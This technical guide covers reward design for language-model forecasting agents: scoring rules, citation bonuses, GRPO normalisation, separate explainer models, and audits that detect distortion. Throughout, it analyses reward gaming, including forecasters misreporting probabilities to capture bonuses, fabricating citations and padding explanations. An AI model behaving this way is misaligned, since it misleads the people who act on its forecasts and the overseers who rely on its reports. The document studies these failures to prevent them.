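The reward can also distort the reported probability if the reader sees it. Suppose the reader moves only halfway from 0.50 towards whatever the forecaster reports. A forecaster that believes 0.60 can bring the reader to 0.60 by reporting 0.70. If the reward gives the forecaster's own Brier score the same weight as the reader's, its best report is 0.62. Hiding the probability from the reader removes this incentive. It also keeps the number's effect on the reader out of the explanation's score, provided the text doesn't reveal the number.

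A forecaster who moves the reader from 0.50 to 0.60 by citing an invented speech gets the same reward as one who does so by citing a real speech, because the reward depends only on the reader's final probability. The designer therefore has to check citations separately.

### When good arguments change nobody's mind

An explanation earns nothing under this kind of reward if its readers don't respond to it, however much information it contains. A 2022 tournament on risks to humanity gave forecasters an incentive to persuade each other, with little effect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the incentives to encourage rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. *The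 Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type, and then joined mixed groups.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after four months, specialists and superforecasters had not materially changed each other's views. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. They point out that the lack of change would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence. They think it more likely that people looked for support for what they already believed, since they would not soon be embarrassed by the right answer.

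The format may have contributed. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results described hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and discussion threads poorly suited to complex disagreements.

A smaller follow-up makes lack of effort a less convincing explanation. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the other at 0.1%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. The answer to even the most informative short-term question they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage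 point by 2030.

The lack of movement doesn't show that the arguments were bad, and accuracy so far hasn't shown which side should have changed its forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had performed about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*), but that doesn't settle what will happen by 2100.

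People can be more receptive to explanations on questions that resolve soon. In the earlier experiment on accountability, readers changed their forecasts after about one explanation in ten, and most of those changes improved their accuracy. A designer who wants to set rewards using a model as the reader should first test how the model responds on questions that have already resolved. Its forecasts should move towards the outcome, on average, when it receives evidence that careful forecasters relied on, and should not change when it receives an irrelevant detail such as the number of committee members.

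## Attach the extra reward and set its weight

After deciding what to reward, a designer still has to combine that reward with the accuracy score. Whether a citation bonus distorts the reported probability depends on when the forecaster earns it and how much it varies between the answers that training compares. Some designers may not need a bonus, because a larger accuracy score already rewards research.

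### Try paying more for accuracy first

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) compares how much research different proper scores encourage. In its model, a forecaster must give the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. The forecaster starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Today it can flip the coin as often as it likes. Each flip represents a piece of research and deducts c from its payoff. The forecaster stops when further flips would deduct more than they add to its expected score.

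After n flips, one more flip improves the expected Brier score of a forecaster with belief q by q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². The first flip improves it by about 0.028, and the eleventh by about 0.0015 if the first ten were half heads. If each flip carries a penalty of 0.0001, the forecaster stops after about 50 flips when the coin is fair, and after about 30 when heads has a 10% chance.

For other proper scores, the number of flips is roughly

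√(p(1 − p) × G″(p) / 2c),

where p is the coin's true chance of heads and G″ measures, as before, how steeply the score penalizes a misreport. A score that penalizes misreports more heavily at some probability therefore also pays for more research there.

The simplest change is to multiply the whole score. Doubling it has the same effect as halving the effort research takes. The forecaster flips about 41% more often, and its average error falls by about 16%. In the rate-cut example, the forecaster would earn 0.02 instead of 0.01 for spending an hour on the committee members' speeches, enough to justify effort worth 0.015. Doubling the Brier score also halves the distortion from any smooth bonus that stays the same size.

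Changing the shape of the score helps less. Neyman and colleagues derive a formula for the average error when research takes little effort. To compare scores, they scale them so that a perfectly informed forecaster earns the same average from each and one who always says 50% earns nothing. The formula then gives an error about 7% lower under the log score than under the Brier score, and about 10% lower under the best possible score.

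There is evidence that an accuracy score alone can improve a language model's research, even though the model doesn't calculate the value of its next search during training. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search a news archive, read articles, run calculations and forecast the same event on several dates. They rewarded it with the negative Brier score and penalized only badly formatted output. On Forecast-Dojo questions, training improved the Brier score of the underlying model, GLM-4.5-Air, from 0.731 to 0.626. The scale runs from 0 to 2 because these questions can have more than two outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model, scored 0.624 with the same tools.

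To test whether training had improved the agent's research, Ye and colleagues took the articles it had collected before and after training and gave them to four models that could not search. All four forecast better from the articles collected after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the agent's improvement came from forecasting better with the same information, since the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both had identical articles.

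They also trained the same model with the method of Chandak and colleagues, which supplies fixed passages instead of letting the model search. When later given search tools, this version used them 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training, and its Brier score was 0.765, worse than the untrained model's. A model can hardly learn to search from an accuracy score if it never searches during training.

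### Require an explanation instead of rewarding it

A better accuracy score still gives the forecaster no reason to show its sources or explain itself. A designer can require both. This doesn't change which probability is best to report, as long as the requirement is equally easy to meet at every probability.

AlphaBet's format penalty is a simple case. The total reward is

−Brier score − 1.0 × (1 − a) − 0.5 × (1 − t).

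Here a is the share of answer checks that the forecast passes, and t is the share of the agent's tool calls that name a tool that exists. The answer checks test whether a program can read the answer, whether the probabilities are numbers and whether they add up to about 1. If a and t are both 1, the forecast loses no reward.

Ye and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't change which forecasts are best:

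1. The penalty can only lower the total, so no forecaster's total exceeds its accuracy score.
2. No accuracy score exceeds the best one attainable.
3. They assume that some forecaster attains the best accuracy score and passes every check. Its total equals that best score.
4. Any forecaster with the highest possible total must therefore have the best accuracy score and no penalty.

The argument applies only to the end point of training. As Ye and colleagues point out, a training step can still raise the total reward without improving the forecasts, for instance by correcting the format.

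The assumption in step 3 can fail when a designer requires sources. Suppose every forecast must cite a source that supports it, and the system gives the worst Brier score, 1, to any forecast that doesn't. If nobody has published a case for a hold, a forecaster with a belief of 0.10 loses 1 by reporting it. It loses only 0.25 by reporting 0.50 and citing a note that predicts a cut. Every forecaster with a belief below 0.50 does best to report 0.50. The designer can remove this problem by also accepting a record of a search that found nothing, as long as the record takes no more effort than a citation.

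The penalty for failing also has to exceed what an honest forecaster expects to lose on a hard question, which is at most 0.25. Otherwise a forecaster near 50% would do better to submit an unreadable answer. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoid this by giving an unreadable answer a score no better than the worst a valid forecast can get.

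Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* requires bots to post a comment explaining their reasoning with each forecast. A bot can do that as easily with a forecast of 0.40 as with one of 0.60, so the rule gives it no reason to misreport. The rule as stated sets no standard for the comment, so one vague sentence would satisfy it. A designer can ask for more, such as two working links and a mechanism of at most 100 words, but has to check that a forecaster could meet each added requirement at any probability.

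### Pay only after a good forecast

Some designers give the bonus only when the forecast turns out well, so that they don't reward well-written nonsense. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that a language model learning from several rewards at once often maximizes whichever is easiest to earn, even when that reward has a low weight. They recommend giving the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. This advice seems to fit citation bonuses, because adding a citation is much easier than improving a forecast.

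Whether this bonus distorts probability reports depends on the threshold. Suppose the forecaster earns 0.05 for a good explanation if its report is on the right side of 50%. With a belief of 0.70, it expects a bonus of 0.035 from any report above 0.50 and 0.015 from any report below. Raising its report from 0.70 to 0.80 doesn't increase the expected bonus and worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01. Whatever the forecaster believes, reporting that belief gives it the best expected score, as long as the designer counts a report of exactly 0.50 as on one side or the other.

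If the forecaster earns the 0.05 only when its report is within 0.2 of the outcome (a Brier score of 0.04 or better), an honest report of 0.70 can never qualify. A report of 0.80 qualifies if the bank cuts, so it earns 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 on average and worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01. Forecasters with beliefs between about 0.62 and 0.80 do best to report 0.80, and those between 0.20 and 0.38 do best to report 0.20. A threshold on the Brier score therefore distorts forecasts, even though it is the most direct way to apply the advice from *GDPO* to them.

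Even the version based on 50% works only if explanations earn the same reward on both sides. If the best explanation earns 0.05 for a cut and 0.03 for a hold, forecasters with beliefs between about 0.43 and 0.50 do best by reporting 0.50. The bonus is also noisy, since a forecaster with a belief of 0.60 and an excellent explanation misses it 40% of the time.

### Multiply by a score that can't be negative

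A designer might multiply the two rewards so that the forecaster needs both a good forecast and a good explanation to earn a high reward. Let g be the quality of the explanation, from 0 to 1.

Multiplying the negative Brier score by g rewards bad explanations instead of good ones. The score is zero or below, so a perfect explanation (g = 1) keeps the whole loss and a worthless one (g = 0) removes it. A forecaster who honestly reports a belief of 0.70 expects −0.21 with a perfect explanation and 0 with gibberish. When g is 0, the reported probability also has no effect on the reward.

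Multiplying g by one minus the Brier score fixes the sign. The expected reward is

g × [1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²].

If g doesn't depend on the report, this is highest at p = q for any g above zero, and a better explanation always earns more.

The table shows the expected reward for a forecaster with a belief of 0.70.

| How the designer combines the rewards | Report of 0.70 | Report of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
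| Brier reward, plus 0.05 for any adequate explanation | −0.160 | −0.170 |
| Brier reward, plus 0.05 if on the right side of 50% | −0.175 | −0.185 |
| Brier reward, plus 0.05 if within 0.2 of the outcome | −0.210 | −0.185 |
| Perfect explanation × negative Brier score | −0.210 | −0.220 |
| Worthless explanation × negative Brier score | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect explanation × (1 − Brier score) | 0.790 | 0.780 |
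| Worthless explanation × (1 − Brier score) | 0 | 0 |

If quality depends on the report, multiplying doesn't help. Suppose g = 0.5 + 0.2p because the judge gives higher scores to confident forecasts of a cut. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.60 then maximizes expected reward by reporting about 0.72. If a bonus of 0.2p were added to the Brier reward instead, the best report would be 0.70. Multiplying distorts the report more because a g below 1 also shrinks the penalty for misreporting. For the same reason, a forecaster whose explanations score only 0.2 has a fifth of the usual incentive to be accurate.

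### Keep the explanation's reward away from the probability

A designer can hide the probability from the judge. If the forecaster can put any text beside any number, the best grade it can get is the same whatever probability it reports, so V is flat.

But hiding the number works only because the forecaster can write text that doesn't fit it. If the judge rewards firm conclusions, the forecaster can honestly report 0.60 and still write that the committee "will certainly vote to cut", which misleads a bond trader who reads the explanation. If the designer adds a check that the wording matches the number, the grade again depends on the reported number. Hiding the number also doesn't help when evidence is easier to find on one side.

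It is safer to have one model forecast and another explain. The designer trains the forecaster on accuracy alone. The explainer receives the forecaster's probability, sources and notes, writes the citations and the mechanism field, and earns the reward for explanation. A program copies the probability into the final answer, so the explainer can't change it.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) gave an early version of this idea. It suggests training a separate model to turn the original model's rough reasoning into a readable proof, because rewarding the original model for readable reasoning might make it less capable or teach it to hide its intentions.

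Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tested the separation on school mathematics. They trained a "solver" to give correct answers, then stopped changing it. A "translator" learned to rewrite the solutions so that a smaller model could check them, and lost reward if it changed the solver's answer. To make that smaller model harder to fool, they also trained the translator to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

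| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model rewarded for both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee mention this as a possible cause of its low accuracy. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

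Their reward penalized the translator for making a solver's wrong answer more convincing than usual, a rule that doesn't carry over to forecasting. A forecast of 0.60 isn't wrong just because the bank holds, so copying the rule would penalize good explanations for bad luck. Rewarding the explainer for improving a separate reader's Brier score avoids this on average.

The main drawback of separation is that the explainer didn't make the forecast. It may give a persuasive reason that the forecaster never considered, so it needs the forecaster's notes and search record. The designer also has to keep the explanation grades out of every decision about the forecaster. Discarding forecasts with poorly graded explanations, for example, would bring the incentive back.

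A designer limited to one model can have it state the probability first, and can apply the explanation's reward only to the words that follow. This protects the probability less than using separate models would, because the same parameters produce the number and the text, so training on the explanation can still change the probability.

### Why a small bonus can dominate training

If the designer adds a bonus to the accuracy score, its nominal size can be misleading. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so the part of the score they share cancels out and only the differences between answers affect training. In the rate-cut example, a citation bonus that ranges from 0 to 0.10 can therefore matter more than its size relative to an expected Brier score of 0.24 suggests.

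Suppose the model samples three answers and the bank cuts. The reported probabilities range from 0.58 to 0.62, so their Brier scores differ by no more than 0.032.

| Report | Brier reward | Citation bonus | Total | Total with a tenth of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | −0.144 | 0 | −0.144 | −0.144 |
| 0.60 | −0.160 | 0.05 | −0.110 | −0.155 |
| 0.58 | −0.176 | 0.10 | −0.076 | −0.166 |

With the full bonus, training reinforces the answer with the worst Brier score because it has the most citations. If the bonus is cut to a tenth of its size, more accurate answers get higher total rewards.

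In other groups, the report of 0.62 may have the most citations. If citations and reports are unrelated, these effects cancel out over many questions and leave only noise, but a lot of it. If the two rewards vary independently over these ranges and in a similar pattern, the citation bonus accounts for about 91% of the variance in the total. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the largest of three rewards also accounts for about 91%. GRPO then divides by the spread of the total, which cuts the signal from accuracy to less than a third of what it would be without the bonus.

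A designer can choose the weight by measuring how much each reward varies within groups of answers to the same question. In this example, a weight of 0.1 reduces the bonus's range to 0.01, about a third of the accuracy reward's range. The designer has to repeat this measurement during training. If the reports later settle between 0.595 and 0.605, their Brier scores differ by only 0.008 when the bank cuts, so the reduced bonus again varies more than the accuracy reward. The check on V is still needed with a small weight, since a bonus with a range of 0.01 can move a report by up to 0.10 if the bonus depends on the probability.

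Liu and colleagues propose a different solution, which is to rescale each reward separately, apply the weights and then add the results. They show that adding rewards before rescaling can erase useful differences. For example, with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, GRPO rescales totals of 0 and 1 to −0.71 and 0.71, and it rescales totals of 0 and 2 to the same values. An answer that earns both rewards therefore gets no more credit than an answer that earns one. On tool-use, mathematics and programming tasks, their method worked better than ordinary GRPO.

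Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, used this method to train a small model that classifies documents and explains its decisions. They weighted a judge's grade for the explanation one fifth as much as correctness. When the model predicted from peer reviews whether a conference would accept a paper, a different judge's average rating of its explanations rose from 3.44 to 3.72 out of 5. For hospital records, the rating rose only from 4.31 to 4.33. Classification did not clearly improve, and Zhou and colleagues left the judge's reward out of their standard version.

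Rescaling each reward separately has two drawbacks for forecasts. First, it magnifies meaningless differences in grades. If a judge grades four explanations between 0.79 and 0.81, rescaling makes those gaps as large as the gaps between excellent and terrible explanations. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing by the spread does harm when rewards are noisy and close together, as a judge's grades often are. The second, more serious drawback is that dividing the accuracy score by its spread changes which probability training favors.

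### Dividing by the spread changes the target

GRPO normally subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Subtracting the average is harmless for a proper score, because Ye and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the expected direction of training and only makes each step slightly smaller.

The division causes the problem. For example, a forecaster may believe that the bank will cut rates with probability 0.60 and give reports that vary between 0.58 and 0.62. Training pushes the reports up if the bank cuts rates and down if it holds them.

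| | Bank cuts (60%) | Bank holds (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the push | Up | Down |
| Difference in Brier score between 0.58 and 0.62 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| Difference × probability | 0.0192 | 0.0192 |
| Same calculation after dividing each difference by itself | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Without the division, the two pushes balance at the honest report because the downward push is less frequent but stronger. Division makes them equally strong, so the more frequent upward push raises the reports.

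In general, Ye and colleagues show that with large groups, training moves the reports towards a new target. Each outcome's probability is divided by the spread of scores when that outcome happens, plus a small constant, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Ignoring the constant, the target here is

(0.60/0.032) / (0.60/0.032 + 0.40/0.048) = 0.69.

The target then moves with the reports. When the reports center on 0.69, the target is about 0.77. If the reports stay close together and nothing else intervenes, they keep rising towards 1. Ye and colleagues credit Bereket and Leskovec with finding this overconfidence earlier on yes-or-no questions. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

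The theorem assumes fixed evidence, but a real agent finds different articles on each attempt, so Ye and colleagues also tested the effect in training, with the Brier score and the log score as rewards. Each pair of runs differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation. The table gives the Brier scores after 39 steps, again on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Reward in training | Divided by the standard deviation? | Brier score | Invalid forecasts out of 3,188 |
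|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 13 |

Both runs with the division scored worse than the untrained model (0.731). In the pair trained on the Brier score, about half the gap comes from the 121 invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible score. In the pair trained on the log score, nearly all of the gap comes from probabilities that were too extreme, as the theory predicts for yes-or-no questions.

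The models were about equally good at picking the most likely outcome, with no statistically significant differences, so a designer who tracked only the share of correct predictions would have missed the problem. The statistical tests account for the choice of questions but not for chance differences between training runs, so repeated runs would make the size of the effect more certain. Its direction is well supported, since the theory predicts it and it appeared with both scores.

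When Liu and colleagues removed the division while training a small model to use tools, the model learned to make correct calls but did not reliably learn the required format. This problem did not appear in AlphaBet, which produced 3 invalid forecasts instead of 121 under the Brier score. It therefore makes sense, when training a forecaster, to subtract the average without dividing and to set the bonus's weight from the measured differences.

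A penalty for drifting away from the original model, usually called a KL penalty, needs the same scrutiny. Many training methods include one to keep the model's behavior stable. Turtel and colleagues left it out because it makes the model trade off forecast quality against staying close to the original. If the original model usually gave 0.50 on questions like the rate cut, the penalty acts as an extra reward for reports near 0.50.

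### Different proper scores train different forecasters

The choice of accuracy score also affects what the model learns, even without a bonus. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, with five strictly proper scores on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news. They used the same questions, number of training steps and other settings for all five scores, and did not divide by the standard deviation.

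Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which is p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) if the event happens and (1 − p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²) if it does not. The other two scoring rules come from the beta family, which lets a designer choose which probabilities have mistakes penalized most. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most on probabilities near 50%.

The table shows the results on 965 questions held back from training, with the Brier score on its usual scale from 0 to 1.

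| Score used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Average output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| Untrained model | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

All five scores improved the model, and four of them led to very similar Brier scores. Beta(8,8) did worst, particularly on calibration, probably because misreporting low probabilities barely lowers its expected reward. At a probability of 0.10, its G″ is only about 0.002, compared with 2 for the Brier score. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many good forecasts should have been low. Bonuses also distort reports more under a score like this. An extra reward of 0.01p would move the best report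 for a belief of 0.10 to about 0.19 under Beta(8,8), but only to 0.105 under the Brier score.

Most of these results come from one training run per score. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three runs each. The log-trained models had a slightly better average on both scores and a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066). All three log-trained models beat every Brier-trained model on the log score, but the runs overlapped on the Brier score and on calibration error. A statistical model of the errors showed a more consistent difference, in which Brier-trained models drew more useful information from the evidence and log-trained models had less bias and less random variation. Lower variation matters more if a client acts on single forecasts. If the designer averages many forecasts, much of the random variation cancels, so the extra information becomes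 more valuable.

Developers usually limit the log score's penalty, so the limit also needs checking. If a forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability below 0.001, AlphaBet's version uses 0.001 instead. Ye and colleagues show that this makes the score improper, because a forecaster that believes an event has a probability of 0.0005 does better by reporting 0. The gain is tiny, but a designer should use a lower limit or the Brier score for forecasts of very rare disasters.

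Output length varied more than accuracy did. The model trained with Beta(8,8) wrote more than seven times as much as the model trained with the spherical score, although neither was rewarded for its reasoning. So if explanations get longer after a designer adds a bonus for them, the bonus may not be the cause. Training a second model with the same accuracy score but no bonus would help show whether it is.

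## Test whether the reward is distorting forecasts

An auditor can detect distorted probabilities, invented sources and padding by comparing an agent that has the extra reward with the same agent without it. The audit has six steps:

1. Choose a set of questions and fix the material that both versions may search.
2. Run both versions on every question, ideally several times each. Both must fill in the same fields, so that only the reward differs.
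3. Compare the two versions' reports, question by question.
4. Check both versions' calibration on questions that have resolved.
5. Open a random sample of each version's citations.
6. Compare the lengths of the explanations, then shorten some of them and see what changes.

If only the rewarded version has to cite sources, the auditor can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the request for sources. Naboulsi handled a similar problem with a prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

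The reports come before the outcomes because a change in the reports is much easier to detect than its effect on accuracy.

### Why outcomes are a weak test

Suppose the forecaster believes 0.50 on every question and the bonus makes it report 0.55. Its Brier score is 0.0475 better when the event happens and 0.0525 worse when it doesn't. The average loss is 0.0025, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05, 20 times as large.

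The number of questions needed to detect a difference is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / average difference)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| What the auditor compares | Average difference | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two versions' Brier scores | 0.0025 | 0.05 | about 3,100 |
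| The rewarded version's reports and the outcomes | 0.05 | 0.50 | about 785 |
| The two versions' reports | 0.05 | 0.10 | about 31 |

The standard deviation of 0.10 in the last row is realistic. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports running one agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. The agent's forecasts on a question had an average standard deviation of 0.08. The difference between two independent runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.11, which raises the number of questions needed to 40. The auditor needs more questions if the bonus affects some questions more than others, and fewer if the auditor averages several runs.

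The figure of 3,100 is a best case, calculated as if the bonus moved every report by exactly 0.05. If the reports also vary between runs as they do in the last row, comparing Brier scores takes about 16,000 questions.

Few test sets are that large. BTF-3, a benchmark of resolved questions from the forecasting company FutureSearch, had 1,515 binary (yes-or-no) questions in mid-2026 and has since grown to 2,015. Even in the best case, comparing Brier scores on 1,515 questions would detect the distortion only about half the time. The same questions would be enough to detect an average shift in the reports of less than one percentage point. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) gives a margin of error of about 0.003 for the difference between two systems' scores on 1,810 shared questions, so a loss of 0.0025 would fall within that margin.

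FutureSearch estimates that a forecast by a frontier agent costs about $1. Forty questions with two versions each would cost about $80, compared with more than $6,000 for 3,100 questions. The auditor can also use questions that are still open, because comparing reports doesn't require outcomes.

However, a shift in the reports doesn't show which version is more accurate. The bonus may have led the agent to do more research and form a better belief. The auditor can rule out differences in research by giving both versions the same fixed set of articles, as Ye and colleagues did to separate better searching from better forecasting. Any remaining shift must come from how the agent interprets or reports the evidence. The auditor still needs outcomes to find out which version is more accurate. Judging by the table, comparing reports directly with outcomes takes about a quarter as many questions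 as comparing Brier scores.

The recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues checked 100 automatically resolved questions by hand in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). Two had the wrong answer, and the system should have cancelled two others. If 2% of outcomes are reversed, events that deserve a forecast of 95% will appear to happen about 93% of the time, which makes accurate forecasts look slightly overconfident. This error affects both versions, so the auditor should compare them with each other as well as with perfect calibration.

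### Prompt the finished agent or retrain it

The quickest way to create the rewarded version is to tell a trained agent about the bonus, for example that it will earn 0.03 for two supporting citations. If reading this changes the probabilities it reports, that is a useful warning, but the agent may only be following what it takes to be an instruction.

If the forecasts don't shift, the bonus may still be unsafe, because this test doesn't train the agent on it. During training, a model can find a habit by chance that raises its reward and that it would never have worked out from the rule.

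A developer can test directly whether the bonus distorts forecasts by retraining two copies of the same model on the same questions for the same number of steps, adding the bonus for only one copy. The auditor then gives both copies an identical prompt that doesn't mention a bonus, so any difference in their forecasts reflects what they learned.

Ye and colleagues used paired runs like these to test dividing by the standard deviation. They scored every saved checkpoint and found that the damage to the probability scores grew during training, so an auditor who tests only an early checkpoint could miss it.

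Two training runs can also differ by chance. Suppose the average reports of identically trained models vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. The gap between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so a gap of 0.05 would not be convincing evidence that the bonus caused it. Adding questions would measure these two models more precisely, but it wouldn't reduce the variation between runs. Averaging three runs of each version would reduce the standard deviation of the gap to about 0.016.

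It makes sense to test the bonus with a prompt first and retrain the model only if the bonus is still worth having. If the prompt alone shifts the reported probabilities by 0.05, the designer can change the bonus before paying for a training run.

### Look for distorted probabilities

The average shift across all questions can hide a distortion. A judge who likes firm conclusions pushes forecasts of 60% up and forecasts of 40% down, and the two changes cancel in the average. The auditor should also measure whether each report has moved away from 50%.

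This measurement needs two runs without the bonus, one to determine which side of 0.50 each report falls on and another to compare with the rewarded run. Suppose an agent's unrewarded reports vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The reports above 0.50 in the first run will average about 0.56, but a second run on the same questions will average 0.50. An auditor who used the first run for both purposes would see a shift of 0.06 towards 0.50 even if the bonus had no effect, which is enough to hide a real push of 0.05 away from 0.50.

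A citation bonus is more likely to move reports towards the side with more sources. Before running either version, the auditor can have a separate model search for sources on each side and record which side has more. The most informative questions are those where the less likely side has more sources, because a push towards easy citations and a push away from 50% would then move the report in opposite directions.

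Threats and announcements often make one answer to a question easier to support with quotations. Liptay and colleagues describe a forecast of whether Nigerian university staff would hold a long strike. One agent gave it a 72% probability, relying on the union president's statement that there would be "no going back". A more accurate system gave 30%, partly because negotiations had already made progress on five of the seven demands. The strike did not happen. Neither system had a citation bonus, and one outcome can't show which probability was better. But a forecaster rewarded for quotations would have found the case for a strike much easier to support.

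The auditor can also ask for support for the opposite answer. In the rate-cut example, one run must give two sources for a cut before it states a probability, and another must give two for a hold. Both runs receive the same documents, because otherwise part of any gap between their probabilities could be a reasonable response to new evidence. If the agent reports 0.66 in the first run and 0.54 in the second, and this gap persists over repeated runs, the side it has to support changes its probability by 0.12. A separate pair of runs with free searching is still useful, because the number of searches in each helps to estimate how much more effort one side takes to support.

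Listing all the reported probabilities can reveal a bonus for reaching a threshold. If the rewarded version often reports exactly 0.80 but rarely reports anything from 0.70 to 0.79, and the other version has no such gap, a bonus or filter probably starts at 0.80.

Once outcomes are known, the auditor should separate calibration from refinement, which measures how well the reports distinguish events that happen from events that don't. A bonus that adds 0.10 to every report damages calibration but leaves refinement unchanged, because the forecasts still sort the questions the same way. A threshold bonus can damage both, because it leads forecasters to report the same probability for different beliefs.

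Good calibration alone isn't enough to pass an agent. Of the four agents Liptay and colleagues compared, Grok 4.20 was the best calibrated but the least accurate, with a Brier score of 0.165, versus 0.131 for the most accurate.

### Audit citations and the judge

Fabrication rates vary so widely between models that an auditor can't use one model's rate for another. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Existence and accuracy also need separate checks, because in the same study Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave as many verifiable references as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the correct authors less than half as often.

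The auditor should draw citations at random from each version, preferably one per forecast, because citations in the same answer often share a fault. Detecting a rise in fabrication from 5% to 10% takes about 435 citations from each version, even if the checks are perfect.

With that many citations, the auditor will probably need a language model as the judge, and the judge will make mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for them using a smaller sample that people have also labeled. If the judge catches a share s of fabricated citations and wrongly flags a share f of real ones, then

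true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

Suppose s is 0.78 and f is 0.10, and the judge flags 14% of citations without the bonus and 20% with it. The corrected rates are about 6% and 15%, so the fabrication rate has more than doubled.

But the judge may make different mistakes on the two versions. If the bonus leads the agent to cite more articles behind paywalls, the judge might wrongly flag 16% of its real citations. The corrected fabrication rate with the bonus would then also be about 6%, so the bonus would not have increased fabrication. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of error rates fits every model. The auditor should label a sample from each version and report both error rates with their margins of error.

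The labeled samples also need enough fabricated citations. In Naboulsi's first check, the process agreed with the human labels on 96% of 50 citations, but 88% were real, so a judge that called every citation real would have scored 88%. The later sample of 150 deliberately included more fabrications.

The order of judging can also distort the comparison. Naboulsi's judge labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of citations had barely changed. If it had judged one version's citations before the other's, this drift would have looked like an effect of the bonus. The auditor should shuffle the two versions' citations together and hide from the judge which version each came from.

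### Shorten the explanations

Length alone doesn't prove that the agent is padding, because a longer explanation may contain more useful evidence. To test for padding, an editor who can't see the grades cuts each explanation to its sources and the main steps of the mechanism. The judge grades the long and short versions separately, and a fixed reader model gives a probability after reading each one.

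Suppose the judge grades a five-paragraph explanation of the rate cut 0.80 and a two-sentence version 0.60, while the reader puts the probability of a cut at 0.60 after reading either one. The extra paragraphs raised the grade without improving the reader's forecast. The auditor can tell this before the bank decides, because two identical probabilities get the same Brier score whatever happens.

If the reader's probability changes, the editor has removed something that influenced it. Testing whether that material made the reader more accurate requires outcomes from many questions.

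The editor also runs the reverse test, adding two true but irrelevant paragraphs, such as a history of the bank's committee, to a short explanation. If the grade rises, the agent can increase its reward by padding, even if it hasn't yet learned to do so.

### Keep the answers out of tests on past events

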